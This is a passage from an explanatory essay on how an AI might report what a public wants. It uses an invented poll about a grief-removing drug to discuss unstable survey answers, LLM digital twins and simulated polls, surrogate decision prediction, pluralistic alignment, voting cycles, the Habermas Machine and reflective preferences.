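The more consistent half of people gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average than those of the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by roughly half that amount, though the paper's abstract presents the full 13.2 points as the effect of removing them.

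Filtering also flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6 per cent of requests. In an appendix, the researchers describe a simulation of this with panels of five people. Drawing the panels only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing them only from the less consistent half flipped 11, but the researchers don't explain how these counts relate to the percentage. Since removing the consistent people also flips verdicts, some flips may come simply from having different people on a small panel.

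One weakness of the measure is that someone who carefully distinguishes mild requests from grave ones on the same theme will also have widely spread scores. The lenient half might include people who draw finer distinctions, as well as people who have no view. This makes the result weaker evidence of non-attitudes than the repeated scores in PRISM. It still suggests that leaving inconsistent people out of a poll about the grief drug could change the majority, so the ministry should see the figures with and without them.

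Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain their results, because inconsistencies remain among raters who pass attention checks and score clear cases consistently. The slow, confirmed changes of mind in the kidney study support this. Averaging many answers cancels random errors but not errors that lean in one direction. More elaborate statistical models could allow for such a lean, but the researchers reply that a single model of noise would still fail to separate answers that contain no information from answers that are informative as long as the wording stays fixed.

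The cost of testing seems manageable. The researchers estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items in a $5,000 rating project would add about $250. They acknowledge that human ratings may matter less to AI training in future, and that nobody knows how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they affect the finished models.

### One drug, two wordings

Suppose the ministry runs two polls on the grief drug. In this invented example, 64 per cent of people want the drug offered when the ministry describes it as "ending prolonged suffering", but 38 per cent do when the ministry describes it as "no longer missing someone who has died".

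A newspaper could report either majority. The two polls don't show how many people change their answer with the wording, so a careful model couldn't report that 26 per cent do. If the same people had answered both questions, the share who changed their answer could be as low as 26 per cent or as high as 98 per cent, with 62 per cent saying yes only to the first wording and 36 per cent saying yes only to the second. To find out, the ministry has to put both questions to the same people, preferably some weeks apart.

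Suppose it does, and gets these invented results:

| | Yes to "no longer missing someone" | No to "no longer missing someone" |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes to "ending prolonged suffering"** | 31% | 33% |
| **No to "ending prolonged suffering"** | 7% | 29% |

Now 31 per cent support offering the drug under both descriptions, 29 per cent oppose it under both, and 40 per cent change their answer depending on the description. An honest model could report those figures, but not that people want the drug offered or that they don't.

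This suggests a rule for when a model may use the plain sentence "people want X". Let F be a set of fair elicitation procedures. A person has a stable yes if

r_a(X, c) = yes for every procedure c in F

and "people want X" is justified only if most people have a stable yes. The rule has to look at individuals, because a poll can give the same total twice while the people behind it change sides. If 60 per cent say yes to each of two wordings, for instance, the share who say yes to both could be as low as 20 per cent. The rule should also forgive an occasional slip, since nobody answers dozens of questions perfectly.

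### Who decides which procedures are fair

The rule depends heavily on what counts as fair. A fair procedure clearly shouldn't describe the drug falsely, and it should let people say that they have no opinion, which made a large difference with the Public Affairs Act. But people who support the drug could object that "no longer missing someone who has died" is designed to frighten, and that it is inaccurate because those who take the drug remember their dead as clearly as before. Opponents could reply that "ending prolonged suffering" sounds like an advertisement and leaves out what people would lose. If the ministry judges the wording about missing someone unfair and excludes it, that judgement produces the result, and the ministry can announce that a clear majority wants the drug.

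Ghafouri and colleagues faced the same problem on a smaller scale, because one researcher decided which pairs of requests were equivalent. In one such pair, both requests ask how to find weaknesses in an app, but only one specifies that nobody will exploit them, and the other asks for detailed steps. A person who scores the two requests differently could be responding to these differences. Elsewhere in the test, the researcher treated a stated protective purpose as a good reason for a lower score.

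No formula determines which procedures belong in F, and asking the public to choose them would also require a fairly worded question. A model can list the procedures behind its report and show how the result changes when it removes one. It could also let each side of the dispute write a question. If people still support the drug when its opponents wrote the question, it is hard to attribute that support to the wording.

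Even an answer that passes every test may not mean what it appears to mean. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who judge whether an AI's reply is "helpful". One may take the word to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both can apply their own meaning consistently for years. Similarly, one person may support the grief drug because "grief" makes her think of a neighbour who hasn't left the house since his wife died, while another may oppose it because he thinks of an ordinary funeral. Their answers would stay the same over time and when the question was reworded, yet they might agree about both cases. An AI would have to find out what they had in mind before reporting that they disagree.

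### What unstable answers still reveal

Most answers in the kidney study and the PluriHarms wording test held steady, so these results don't show that people rarely know what they want. Someone who fails the tests may still have a real attitude. For example, a man who gives muddled answers about the grief drug might be furious if a hospital gave it to his mother. In a later reassessment, Zaller wrote that his model overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape and that people may be unable to express in a survey.

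Constructed preferences are informative too. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing one option over another in three-quarters of the conditions where someone faces the choice can count as a weak preference. How people switch can be just as useful. In the invented survey, 33 per cent of people wanted the drug offered to end suffering but not to stop anyone missing the dead. They may well want the bereaved to have relief and still miss the people they lost. The ministry could ask them about a drug that dulls the worst of the first year and then wears off. It would never have thought to ask this if the model had left them out as people without a view.

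## Predicting what people would say about something new

Rewording a question, or asking it again a month later, only works when there are people to ask. The health ministry may need an answer sooner, while the grief drug is still confidential, or it may have twenty possible rules for selling the drug and only enough money to poll on two. It could ask a language model what people would say. Researchers have compared many such forecasts with real answers. Their accuracy depends on whether the model is predicting the answers of a population or of one person, and on how closely the question resembles ones people have answered before.

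### Building a simulated respondent

The usual method is to have a model play a respondent. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) includes a typical instruction to act as a survey participant, with a profile of someone's background and earlier answers, and respond as that person probably would. Researchers can repeat this for a thousand profiles and count the answers to produce a simulated poll. They can also skip the profiles and ask the model directly what share of people would say yes.

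The shortest profiles list a few demographic facts, such as age, income and party. Longer ones include an interview transcript or the person's answers to hundreds of other questions. Researchers call a simulation of a particular person a digital twin. Developers can also fine-tune a model by continuing its training on real survey answers so that it predicts them better.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on the same people. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and views for about two hours each. The participants then completed questionnaires and repeated them two weeks later. In the study's 2026 revision, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The researchers removed questions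 that overlapped substantially with the interview.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a smaller fine-tuned model | 75.2% |
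| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographic facts were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. With the interview and survey answers together, the model closed two-thirds of the gap between that rule's accuracy and people's own consistency. The fine-tuned model did better, but it had trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, which is impossible for a question that nobody has answered.

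The interviews contained explicit answers to only about one in ten questions, and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A widow's account of her husband's last year might help a model infer what she would say about the grief drug, even if the interviewer never mentioned it.

Richer profiles did not make the simulations more accurate when participants played economic games for real money. The simulations were about as accurate as guessing the average choice for everyone. So a model that forecasts a poll on the grief drug well might do worse at forecasting a binding vote.

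### Right about the public, wrong about the person

Suppose 55 per cent of people would say yes to offering the drug. A model that predicts yes for everyone is right about 55 per cent of individuals but badly wrong about the public. A model that assigns yes at random to 55 per cent of people gets the public exactly right, but its chance of being right about any one person is

0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505

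This is hardly better than a coin toss, so a good poll forecast is little evidence of how well the model understands the people polled.

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues at Columbia University (2025) put 500 questions to 2,058 Americans and later repeated some of them. They tested digital twins of these people on questions they had held back. The twins scored 71.7 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent for people's own repeated answers and 59.2 per cent for random guessing. The twins' score was 88 per cent of the people's, but their improvement over guessing was only about 56 per cent as large.

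Many of the held-back questions came from well-known experiments that the model had probably encountered in training. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies. These had 164 outcomes, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to sharing news articles. The researchers measured

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's) / (range of the scale)

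Twins given the person's full set of hundreds of earlier answers scored 0.748, barely more than the 0.746 scored by simulations given only 14 demographic facts. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

The full profiles did help a little with telling people apart. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic simulations might answer 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point for each person, but only the full twins show which person feels less in control. Correlation captures this difference, and it averaged 0.20 between twins and people, compared with 0.15 for demographic simulations. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires, where models often had a low average error because they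 stayed close to typical answers.

Park and colleagues obtained more encouraging results. Their simulations based on demographics matched the real person's answers 61 per cent of the time, but matched a simulation of no specific person 75 per cent of the time. Adding interviews and survey answers raised agreement with the real person to 73 per cent and lowered agreement with the generic simulation to 64 per cent. A newer model may explain part of the improvement, but Peng and colleagues had also tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their twins still performed modestly at best. The type of question probably matters too, since the General Social Survey asks about familiar subjects such as religion and family.

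### Forecasting group results

The Columbia twins' group averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking only ten people would give roughly the same error.

Models seem better at predicting how an experiment will change people's answers. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Across 476 effects, its predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

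However, predictions can have large errors even when they correlate highly with real results. If every predicted effect were five times its real size, the correlation would still be perfect. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues simulated, the typical predicted effect was 4.9 times its real size even with the richest profiles, yet the correlation was 0.92.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked models to forecast effect sizes directly. The models read researchers' registered plans for their studies, mostly randomized trials, and forecast results that became public only after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations across 862 effects from 21 papers, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect from the other papers. Astra's average squared error was also about half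 that of always predicting zero, which would itself have looked fairly accurate because many effects were small.

The ministry, though, wants to know how many people support the drug, not how much some change would shift that number. A model could correctly forecast that mentioning sleepless nights raises support by six points and still be far off on the total.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) gives an example of how much a forecast can depend on a known starting point. Imam, whose company develops a commercial simulation platform, trained a model on published survey results and other statistics from about 40 European countries. The model takes a reference figure, such as the national result for a question, and predicts how a group will differ from it. In a simulation of a planned metro closure, the model predicted that 11.8 per cent of affected riders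 would change their behaviour when it started from a conventional estimate, and 45 per cent when it had none. Without the estimate, its predictions barely changed with the length of the delay, though riders presumably care how long they will be delayed. Nobody can check either figure until the closure happens. The ministry has no earlier national result to supply for the grief drug.

Simulated groups also tend to be too uniform. In 154 of the 164 outcomes that Peng and colleagues tested, the digital twins' answers varied less than people's. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, the simulations had 70 per cent of the spread of people's real answers when based on demographic profiles, and 87 per cent when based on interviews and survey answers.

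The simulated people's answers to different questions were also too closely related. With demographic profiles, the average strength of the correlation between two questions was 0.36, compared with 0.12 among real people. With the richest profiles, it was still 0.21. Simulated people therefore appear to have more organised views than real people. This is a serious flaw if the ministry wants to find out whether people have a settled view.

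A simulated poll can almost entirely miss a large minority. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a vaccine that carried a 5 per cent chance of death but prevented a flu that killed 10 per cent of patients. About 45 per cent of people refused, compared with 4 per cent of their digital twins. Peng and colleagues also found that twins viewed technologies such as algorithmic hiring more favourably than people did. The grief drug is a new medical technology that some people find morally repugnant, so a simulated poll could easily underestimate how many agree with the hospice chaplain.

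### Questions further from the training data

Some apparent predictions of behaviour may come from memory. People often stick with a preselected option. Peng and colleagues found that their twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic published test but not in a new one. A model that has read about an experiment can reproduce its result without being able to predict what people would do in a different situation.

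Training a model on human answers can help it predict answers in unfamiliar studies, but much less than in studies it has partly seen. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. Fine-tuning on some versions of an experiment improved the match between predicted and real answers on its other versions by 71 per cent. The improvement was 49 per cent for new outcome questions and 26 per cent for entirely new studies.

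Imam's results support the same conclusion. On held-out questions, almost all from survey series in its training data, Imam's specialised model had an error 12 per cent lower than that of a simple statistical model. In a separate test on new questions, the general-purpose models Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 were more accurate than the specialised model.

Testing a model on people's later answers is closer to the ministry's situation. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) describes a simulation that uses a person's answers from before 2023 to predict that person's answers from 2023 onwards. But a question that is new to a respondent can still be familiar to the model from other surveys.

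Training a model to be a useful assistant may make it worse at imitating people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) discusses evidence from several model families that this training, called post-training, makes models match human behaviour less closely. An assistant that gives sensible advice about bereavement may not be the best predictor of what bereaved people would say.

It is hard to say how far the grief drug is from the training data. The data includes many novels, sermons and letters about mourning, along with arguments about antidepressants, so a model can identify many of the considerations people would raise. But it has no examples of people weighing those considerations when they could choose not to grieve.

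### Deciding for a patient who can't answer

Doctors and families face a similar problem when a patient can't make a decision. A relative often acts as a surrogate and tries to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that doctors should follow that decision. A prediction can help answer only the factual question.

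A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues covered 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said whether they would want interventions such as resuscitation in hypothetical situations, and surrogates independently predicted their answers. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time overall, 79 per cent when the situation involved the patient's current health and 58 per cent when it involved dementia.

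Discussing these decisions beforehand seems to help less than one might hope. *I Wish I Knew* describes evidence that prior discussions make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, without necessarily making them more accurate. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make hypothetical end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants expected their partner to decide much as they would themselves. A digital twin has a similar weakness, but its answers stay too close to the model's default.

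In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey many people about their characteristics, values and treatment preferences, then use the results to estimate what a similar patient would want. Critics object that doctors should follow a patient's own values, and that what other people of the same age or religion want is a poor substitute.

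In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version to address this objection. It would be a language model fine-tuned on material from the patient's own life, such as social media posts. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* criticises the proposal and argues for a different AI tool. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends it on the grounds that human surrogates are often inaccurate and find the responsibility very stressful. It adds that these decisions often have no medically best option, so the choice depends heavily on the patient's values.

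The twin studies suggest a way to test whether the personalised predictor answers the original objection. If it is no more accurate than a model given only demographic facts, as in the Columbia studies, it may be making the same group-based predictions from more personal data. If it agrees with the patient more often than with the demographic prediction, as the richest simulations by Park and colleagues did, it has at least learned something about the individual.

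*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that researchers use hypothetical scenarios because they can't find out what treatment patients want once they are incapacitated. Accuracy figures for predictions of patients' wishes therefore measure agreement with answers the patients gave while well, and don't show what they want now.

Suppose a woman with dementia asks for her husband every morning and grieves again each time the nurses tell her he is dead. Her daughter has to decide whether her mother would have wanted the grief drug. A predictor could correctly predict what the mother would have told a pollster ten years ago, even though she had never thought about such a situation and might have changed her mind the next day.

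### What a forecast of 55 per cent means

The ministry now asks a model what share of a random sample of 1,000 adults would say yes next month if asked, "Should doctors offer a drug that permanently removes grief?" In this invented example, the model forecasts 55 per cent, with a range of 40 to 70.

The range means little without a stated probability that the result will fall inside it. Vivalt asked for 80 per cent ranges, which should contain the real result about four times in five, and found that the models' ranges roughly did. The ranges also tended to be wider for effects that were harder to predict. If the grief drug forecast has an 80 per cent range and the model's uncertainty follows a bell curve, the forecast implies about a two-in-three chance that a majority would say yes.

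The forecast is only about as precise as a poll of 18 randomly chosen people. The ministry could narrow the range to about four points on either side by asking 300 people. The forecast is more useful when the ministry can't ask anyone yet, or wants to decide which of its twenty rules to poll people about.

The range shows how uncertain the model's forecast of the poll result is, not how uncertain people are about the drug. If everyone had a firm view but the model had little evidence of how many were on each side, the range would be wide. If nobody had a view and everyone chose yes or no at random, a model given this information would forecast 50 per cent, with an 80 per cent range of only 48 to 52. A ministry would be wrong to take that narrow range as a sign of settled opinion.

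The forecast also applies to only one wording of the question. In the earlier invented poll, 38 per cent said yes to "no longer missing someone who has died". That figure is outside the forecast range, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong, because the forecast was for a different question. If the ministry wants a forecast that covers any wording a newspaper might use, the model should give a wider range.

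Good performance elsewhere doesn't guarantee that the range is right for the grief drug either. Vivalt tested forecasts of treatment effects, not of support for an unprecedented medicine. If the model underestimates refusals as badly as the twins did in the vaccine question, 55 per cent is too high, and the real figure could easily be below 40.

Suppose the poll takes place and exactly 55 per cent say yes. As with the nonexistent Public Affairs Act, predicting the answers correctly doesn't show that people hold a view. Predicting each individual's answers accurately doesn't show it either. Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency, so a score of 1 means the twin predicts the person's answers as well as the person's own later answers do. If people answer a yes-or-no question at random, they repeat their answer half the time. A twin that guesses is also right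 half the time, so it scores 1 even though these people have no view.

The ministry could ask the model for forecasts that bear more directly on whether people have a settled view, such as how many would say yes to both wordings, or give the same answer a month later. But simulated people's views are too neatly organised, and simulations can exaggerate the effects of an experiment or miss them. Before relying on such a forecast, the ministry should check it against the answers of a few hundred real people.

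## What to report when people disagree

So far, "people want the grief drug offered" has meant that most people do, which leaves out everyone else. Suppose a poll of 1,000 people finds 500 in favour of offering the drug and 500 against. This result could come from a bitterly divided country or from one where nobody has a view, so the health ministry could be wrong to conclude that the country is divided.

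### Two ways to get fifty-fifty

Two invented towns, Aston and Barton, have 1,000 people each. In Aston, half the people agree with the widow who would take the drug tomorrow, half agree with the hospice chaplain who finds it monstrous, and everyone is sure. In Barton, nobody has a view, so people answer at random. A poll of everyone in either town would split about 500 to 500, and so would a second poll a month later.

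The ministry can see the difference only by comparing each person's two answers. In Aston nobody changes sides, while in Barton about 500 people do. Most real populations are a mixture. If 200 people out of 1,000 change sides, and everyone without a view answers at random, then about 600 people have a firm view under Converse's model.

The two towns call for different decisions. Whatever the ministry does in Aston, it will disappoint about 500 people who care about the outcome, so it has reason to look for a compromise. In Barton, either choice would disappoint hardly anyone, but a good advertising campaign could produce a majority for either side within weeks.

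A model may also say "fifty-fifty" because it doesn't know what people think. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a wide spread in a model's answers may reflect either real disagreement or the model's uncertainty.

A correct total can come from a badly mistaken picture of the public. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, one 80 per cent in favour of something and the other 20 per cent. A model that swaps the two figures gets the total exactly right and each group wrong by 60 points. If the groups were people who have lost a close relative and people who haven't, the ministry could conclude that the bereaved oppose a drug that most of them want.

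### Four forms of report

A model can describe a divided public in several ways. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Form | What the model reports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Most people want the drug offered | How many don't, and why |
| Distribution | 55 per cent say yes, 35 per cent say no and 10 per cent have no view | People's reasons and conditions |
| Range of positions | Some people want relief for the bereaved, some would require a year of mourning first, and some think the living owe grief to the dead | How many people hold each position |
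| Named group | Of people widowed in the past year, 70 per cent say yes | Everyone else |

The last three correspond roughly to three kinds of pluralism that Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguished in AI models. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model can answer faithfully from a particular perspective, such as that of a religious community. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does:

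P_M(y | x) ≈ P_G(y | x)

Here x is the question, y is an answer, M is the model and G is the population.

If 55 per cent of the public says yes, a model built for distributional pluralism answers "yes" 55 per cent of the time and "no" 45 per cent of the time. That is useful for simulating a thousand respondents, but a ministry official who asks once would get only one of the two answers. For a want report, the model has to state the percentages in a single answer.

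Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that each kind has other weaknesses. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. A list of positions can make a fringe view look as common as a popular one, so they suggest stating how much support each position has. A model that speaks for a named group may reduce its members to a stereotype.

The ministry would probably learn most from a list of positions with the share of people who hold each, broken down by group where the data allow. Often a poll includes too few people from a group for this. A poll of 1,000 people might include ten who were widowed in the past year, and a figure of 70 per cent based on ten people has a margin of error of nearly 30 points.

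### How well models represent a range of opinion

Developers usually train a model first to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly. Sorensen and colleagues suspected that this second stage, alignment training, narrows the range of a model's answers. Predicting text rewards a model for matching how often people write different things, but alignment training does not.

Researchers compared models' answers with survey results from Japan and the United States using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Alignment training raised the distance between Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter version and the Japanese public from 0.40 to 0.55, and between the model and the American public from 0.37 to 0.53. The two publics were only 0.26 apart. GPT-3 barely changed on these questions, and on a personality test its aligned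 version was closer to people's answers than the original was. The researchers advised caution about the GPT-3 results because they couldn't confirm how OpenAI had trained the versions they compared.

These models are several generations old. The test also measured the models' own answers to survey questions, not how well they describe other people's. A model that always outputs yes to the grief drug might still predict correctly that 45 per cent of people would say no. The narrowing matters more for simulated polls, where answers do vary too little, though alignment training may not be the cause.

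*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a method in which one model writes personas and their perspectives, and other models use them to estimate how opinion divides. With four small open models, the estimates diverged from real opinion by 8.4 to 26.4 per cent less than those from an earlier method. Neither method used survey results for training.

It is easier to cover every topic people raise than the ways they combine them. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), researchers had models write book reviews as different personas. Gemini 2.5's reviews mentioned 98 per cent of the topics in human reviews, but all the models captured a much smaller share of the overall perspectives. A model writing about the grief drug might mention religion, loyalty and sleepless nights, yet overlook devout people who support the drug because they have seen the harm that sleepless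 nights can do.

Asking several companies' models may not help much. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites a study by Röttger and colleagues that found that models from different providers leaned the same way on political topics. If the models share a bias, their agreement is weak evidence that they have described the public correctly.

### When everyone is sure and the group has no answer

Suppose everyone has a settled view, and the model has complete and accurate information about what everyone thinks. The ministry has three options for the grief drug: ban it, allow it on prescription, or let shops sell it freely. The public consists of three equally large groups, again invented.

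| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditionalists | Ban | Prescription | Free sale | The fewer people take the drug, the better |
| Cautious supporters | Prescription | Free sale | Ban | The bereaved need help, ideally from a doctor |
| Libertarians | Free sale | Ban | Prescription | Doctors shouldn't decide who is allowed to stop grieving |

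Traditionalists and libertarians prefer a ban to prescription, traditionalists and cautious supporters prefer prescription to free sale, and cautious supporters and libertarians prefer free sale to a ban. Each of these majorities is two-thirds of the public, so whichever option the ministry chooses, two-thirds would prefer one particular alternative.

In a voting cycle, each person's ranking of the options is consistent, but there is no answer to which option the public wants, and more polling won't find one.

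The ministry could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. If the first vote is between a ban and prescription, the ban wins and then loses to free sale. If it is between prescription and free sale, prescription wins and then loses to the ban. The option left out of the first vote always wins the second, so an official who sets the order can choose the result even if every vote is counted correctly.

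A different voting rule doesn't help while the groups are equal. Each option is one group's first choice, another's second and another's third, so any rule that treats all groups and all options alike has to declare a tie.

If the groups differ in size, a voting rule can produce a winner, but two rules that both count every person equally may produce different winners. Suppose traditionalists make up 40 per cent of the public, cautious supporters 25 per cent and libertarians 35 per cent. The ban wins if the ministry counts only first choices. But if the ministry eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and holds a run-off, prescription drops out, its supporters switch to free sale, and free sale beats the ban by 60 to 40.

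Rules that take account of how strongly people feel involve a similar choice. Sorensen and colleagues discuss a family of formulas for combining n people's ratings, where j_i is person i's rating of an option:

w_α = ((1/n) Σ j_i^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, this is the ordinary average. A higher α gives more weight to the least satisfied people, and as α grows without limit, only the lowest rating counts. Suppose the widow, her brother and the chaplain rate free sale at 10, 8 and 1, and prescription at 6, 6 and 3. Free sale has the higher average, 6.3 against 5. At α = 1, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, prescription scores higher, 4.8 against 4.3, because the chaplain's dissatisfaction counts for more. The formula assumes that a 6 means the same to all three people, which Sorensen and colleagues note may not be true.

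No survey can settle how much extra weight the least satisfied person deserves, because that is a value judgement. A model that applies a rule without naming it makes that judgement for the ministry. An honest AI reporting on the unequal groups would say that a ban wins on first choices but free sale wins a run-off.

### The Habermas Machine

People who can't agree on any existing option can sometimes agree on a new one, and a language model can help write it. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested a system that drafts statements for divided groups to endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

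In the main experiments, about five people privately wrote short opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted 16 possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and a voting rule called the Schulze method combined the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The system repeated this to produce several statements, which the participants ranked themselves. They then criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to write new versions for them to rank.

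More than 5,000 people in the UK took part in the research. In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators, whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus for winning. The participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. However, the mediators weren't professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, but participants still endorsed them more when the researchers adjusted for length.

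The process also raised agreement within groups by about eight points on average. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. The effect may not be specific to AI, since opinions also seemed to converge in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

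A group can approve of a statement that doesn't report its opinions accurately. Outside judges found no significant difference between the machine and the human mediators in how fairly their statements summarised the group's opinions. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of participants on average. Their opinions had 29 per cent of the weight in the machine's first statements but 36 per cent in the revised ones. Giving the minority extra weight may be a good way to reach agreement, but it makes the statement a less exact report of what the group thinks.

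### Whether the statement reports a want or creates one

Suppose the widow and the chaplain both endorse this statement from the machine: "Bereaved people deserve relief from unbearable pain, and nobody should feel pressured to stop mourning." They may have wanted this all along, or the process may have led them to want it.

The experiments contain evidence of both. In 60 per cent of rounds, participants said their view hadn't changed. Yet in two-thirds of rounds, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. So for some people, the group statement probably expressed a view they already had better than their own words did.

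Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. The share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 per cent before the discussions to 51 per cent afterwards, so a report that most of them wanted this would have been true only afterwards. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused the changes. Whether the later views deserve more weight depends on how deliberation affects people's judgement, but anyone reporting the views should at least say whether they were held before or after the discussions.

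People can also endorse a statement without wanting everything in it. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some may accept it as the outcome of a fair process, which they call "settled disagreement". The widow and the chaplain could both sign the statement above and still disagree about whether to ban the drug. To find out how far they agree, someone has to ask each of them what the statement implies for the three options. If their answers differ, the model should report that they agree on relief without pressure but disagree about the law.

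A model can also write several statements instead of one. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a method by Fish and colleagues for choosing a set of statements that represents a group's opinions in proportion to their support. In a test on abortion policy, 84 per cent of participants said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". A ministry that wants to know what people think would probably find such a set more useful than one statement that everyone can accept.

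### Whether a model should speak for the public

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions. They worry mainly about the people who lose, since democracy lets people with opposed interests live together partly because the losers can see why they lost. Anyone can understand a majority vote and check the count. When a language model writes a consensus statement, nobody can fully inspect how it produced it, and running it again may give a different result. Someone with enough at stake might also manipulate the model. A defeated minority would therefore have little reason to accept the outcome.

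They also doubt that the experimental results would hold in real politics. Participants in these studies, rather like jurors, discuss in good faith questions that mostly don't affect them directly. People whose livelihoods depended on the answer might reject the same statement, or discover that its vagueness had merely hidden their disagreement. People who let a model represent them also miss the chance to change their minds by arguing with their opponents.

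*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reply. The machine's statements are proposals, which people can criticise, revise or reject. The system's voting rule is separate from the language models, so the public can know which rule it uses and demand another. The system could show people its predictions of how they would rank the statements and let them correct mistakes. For a group of 1,000, it could first find common ground at 100 virtual tables of ten and then combine the results in stages, so that people could check their own table's statement.

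This answers much of the objection as long as people have the final vote. Citizens already vote on proposals without knowing how officials drafted them, and they can judge a text on its merits. But whoever controls the drafting still decides which proposals people vote on. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system may predict rankings less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, that participants could gain influence by misstating their opinions, and that statements for very large groups could be bland.

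Lazar and Manuali object to some uses of language models in politics, but they think models could help people find information and understand one another's views. They also think that, with better testing, models could summarise responses to public consultations. A want report fits these uses if the ministry publishes it before a referendum on the grief drug, names the rule behind it and lets people dispute it. If the ministry cancelled the referendum because the model predicted the result with high confidence, the losing side would be right to object, even if the prediction was correct.

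## What people would want after reflection

A referendum on the grief drug would show what people want when hardly anyone has thought about it for more than an hour. The health ministry might care more about what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer. Inferring this reflective preference from what people think now is called extrapolation.

An honest model could also report what people would want after reflection, as long as there is a fact of the matter. Philosophers have doubted that there always is one, mainly because the same person can reach different answers by reflecting in different ways.

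### Advice from a better-informed self

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, the philosopher David Sobel (2009) uses two cases to show that you may benefit from something you don't want, and that getting what you want may not benefit you. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want any, even though she would love it. Someone else may long to marry a man who would make her unhappy.

Ideal-adviser theories base their answer in such cases on what a better version of the person would want. In 1986 Peter Railton tied a person's good to what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. In 1994 Michael Smith gave a similar account of reasons for action, based on what a fully rational version of the person would want her to do. In both theories the adviser wants things for the actual person, whose position differs from the adviser's. A widow who knew everything about the grief drug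 would not need a leaflet on its effects, but she would want her actual self to read one.

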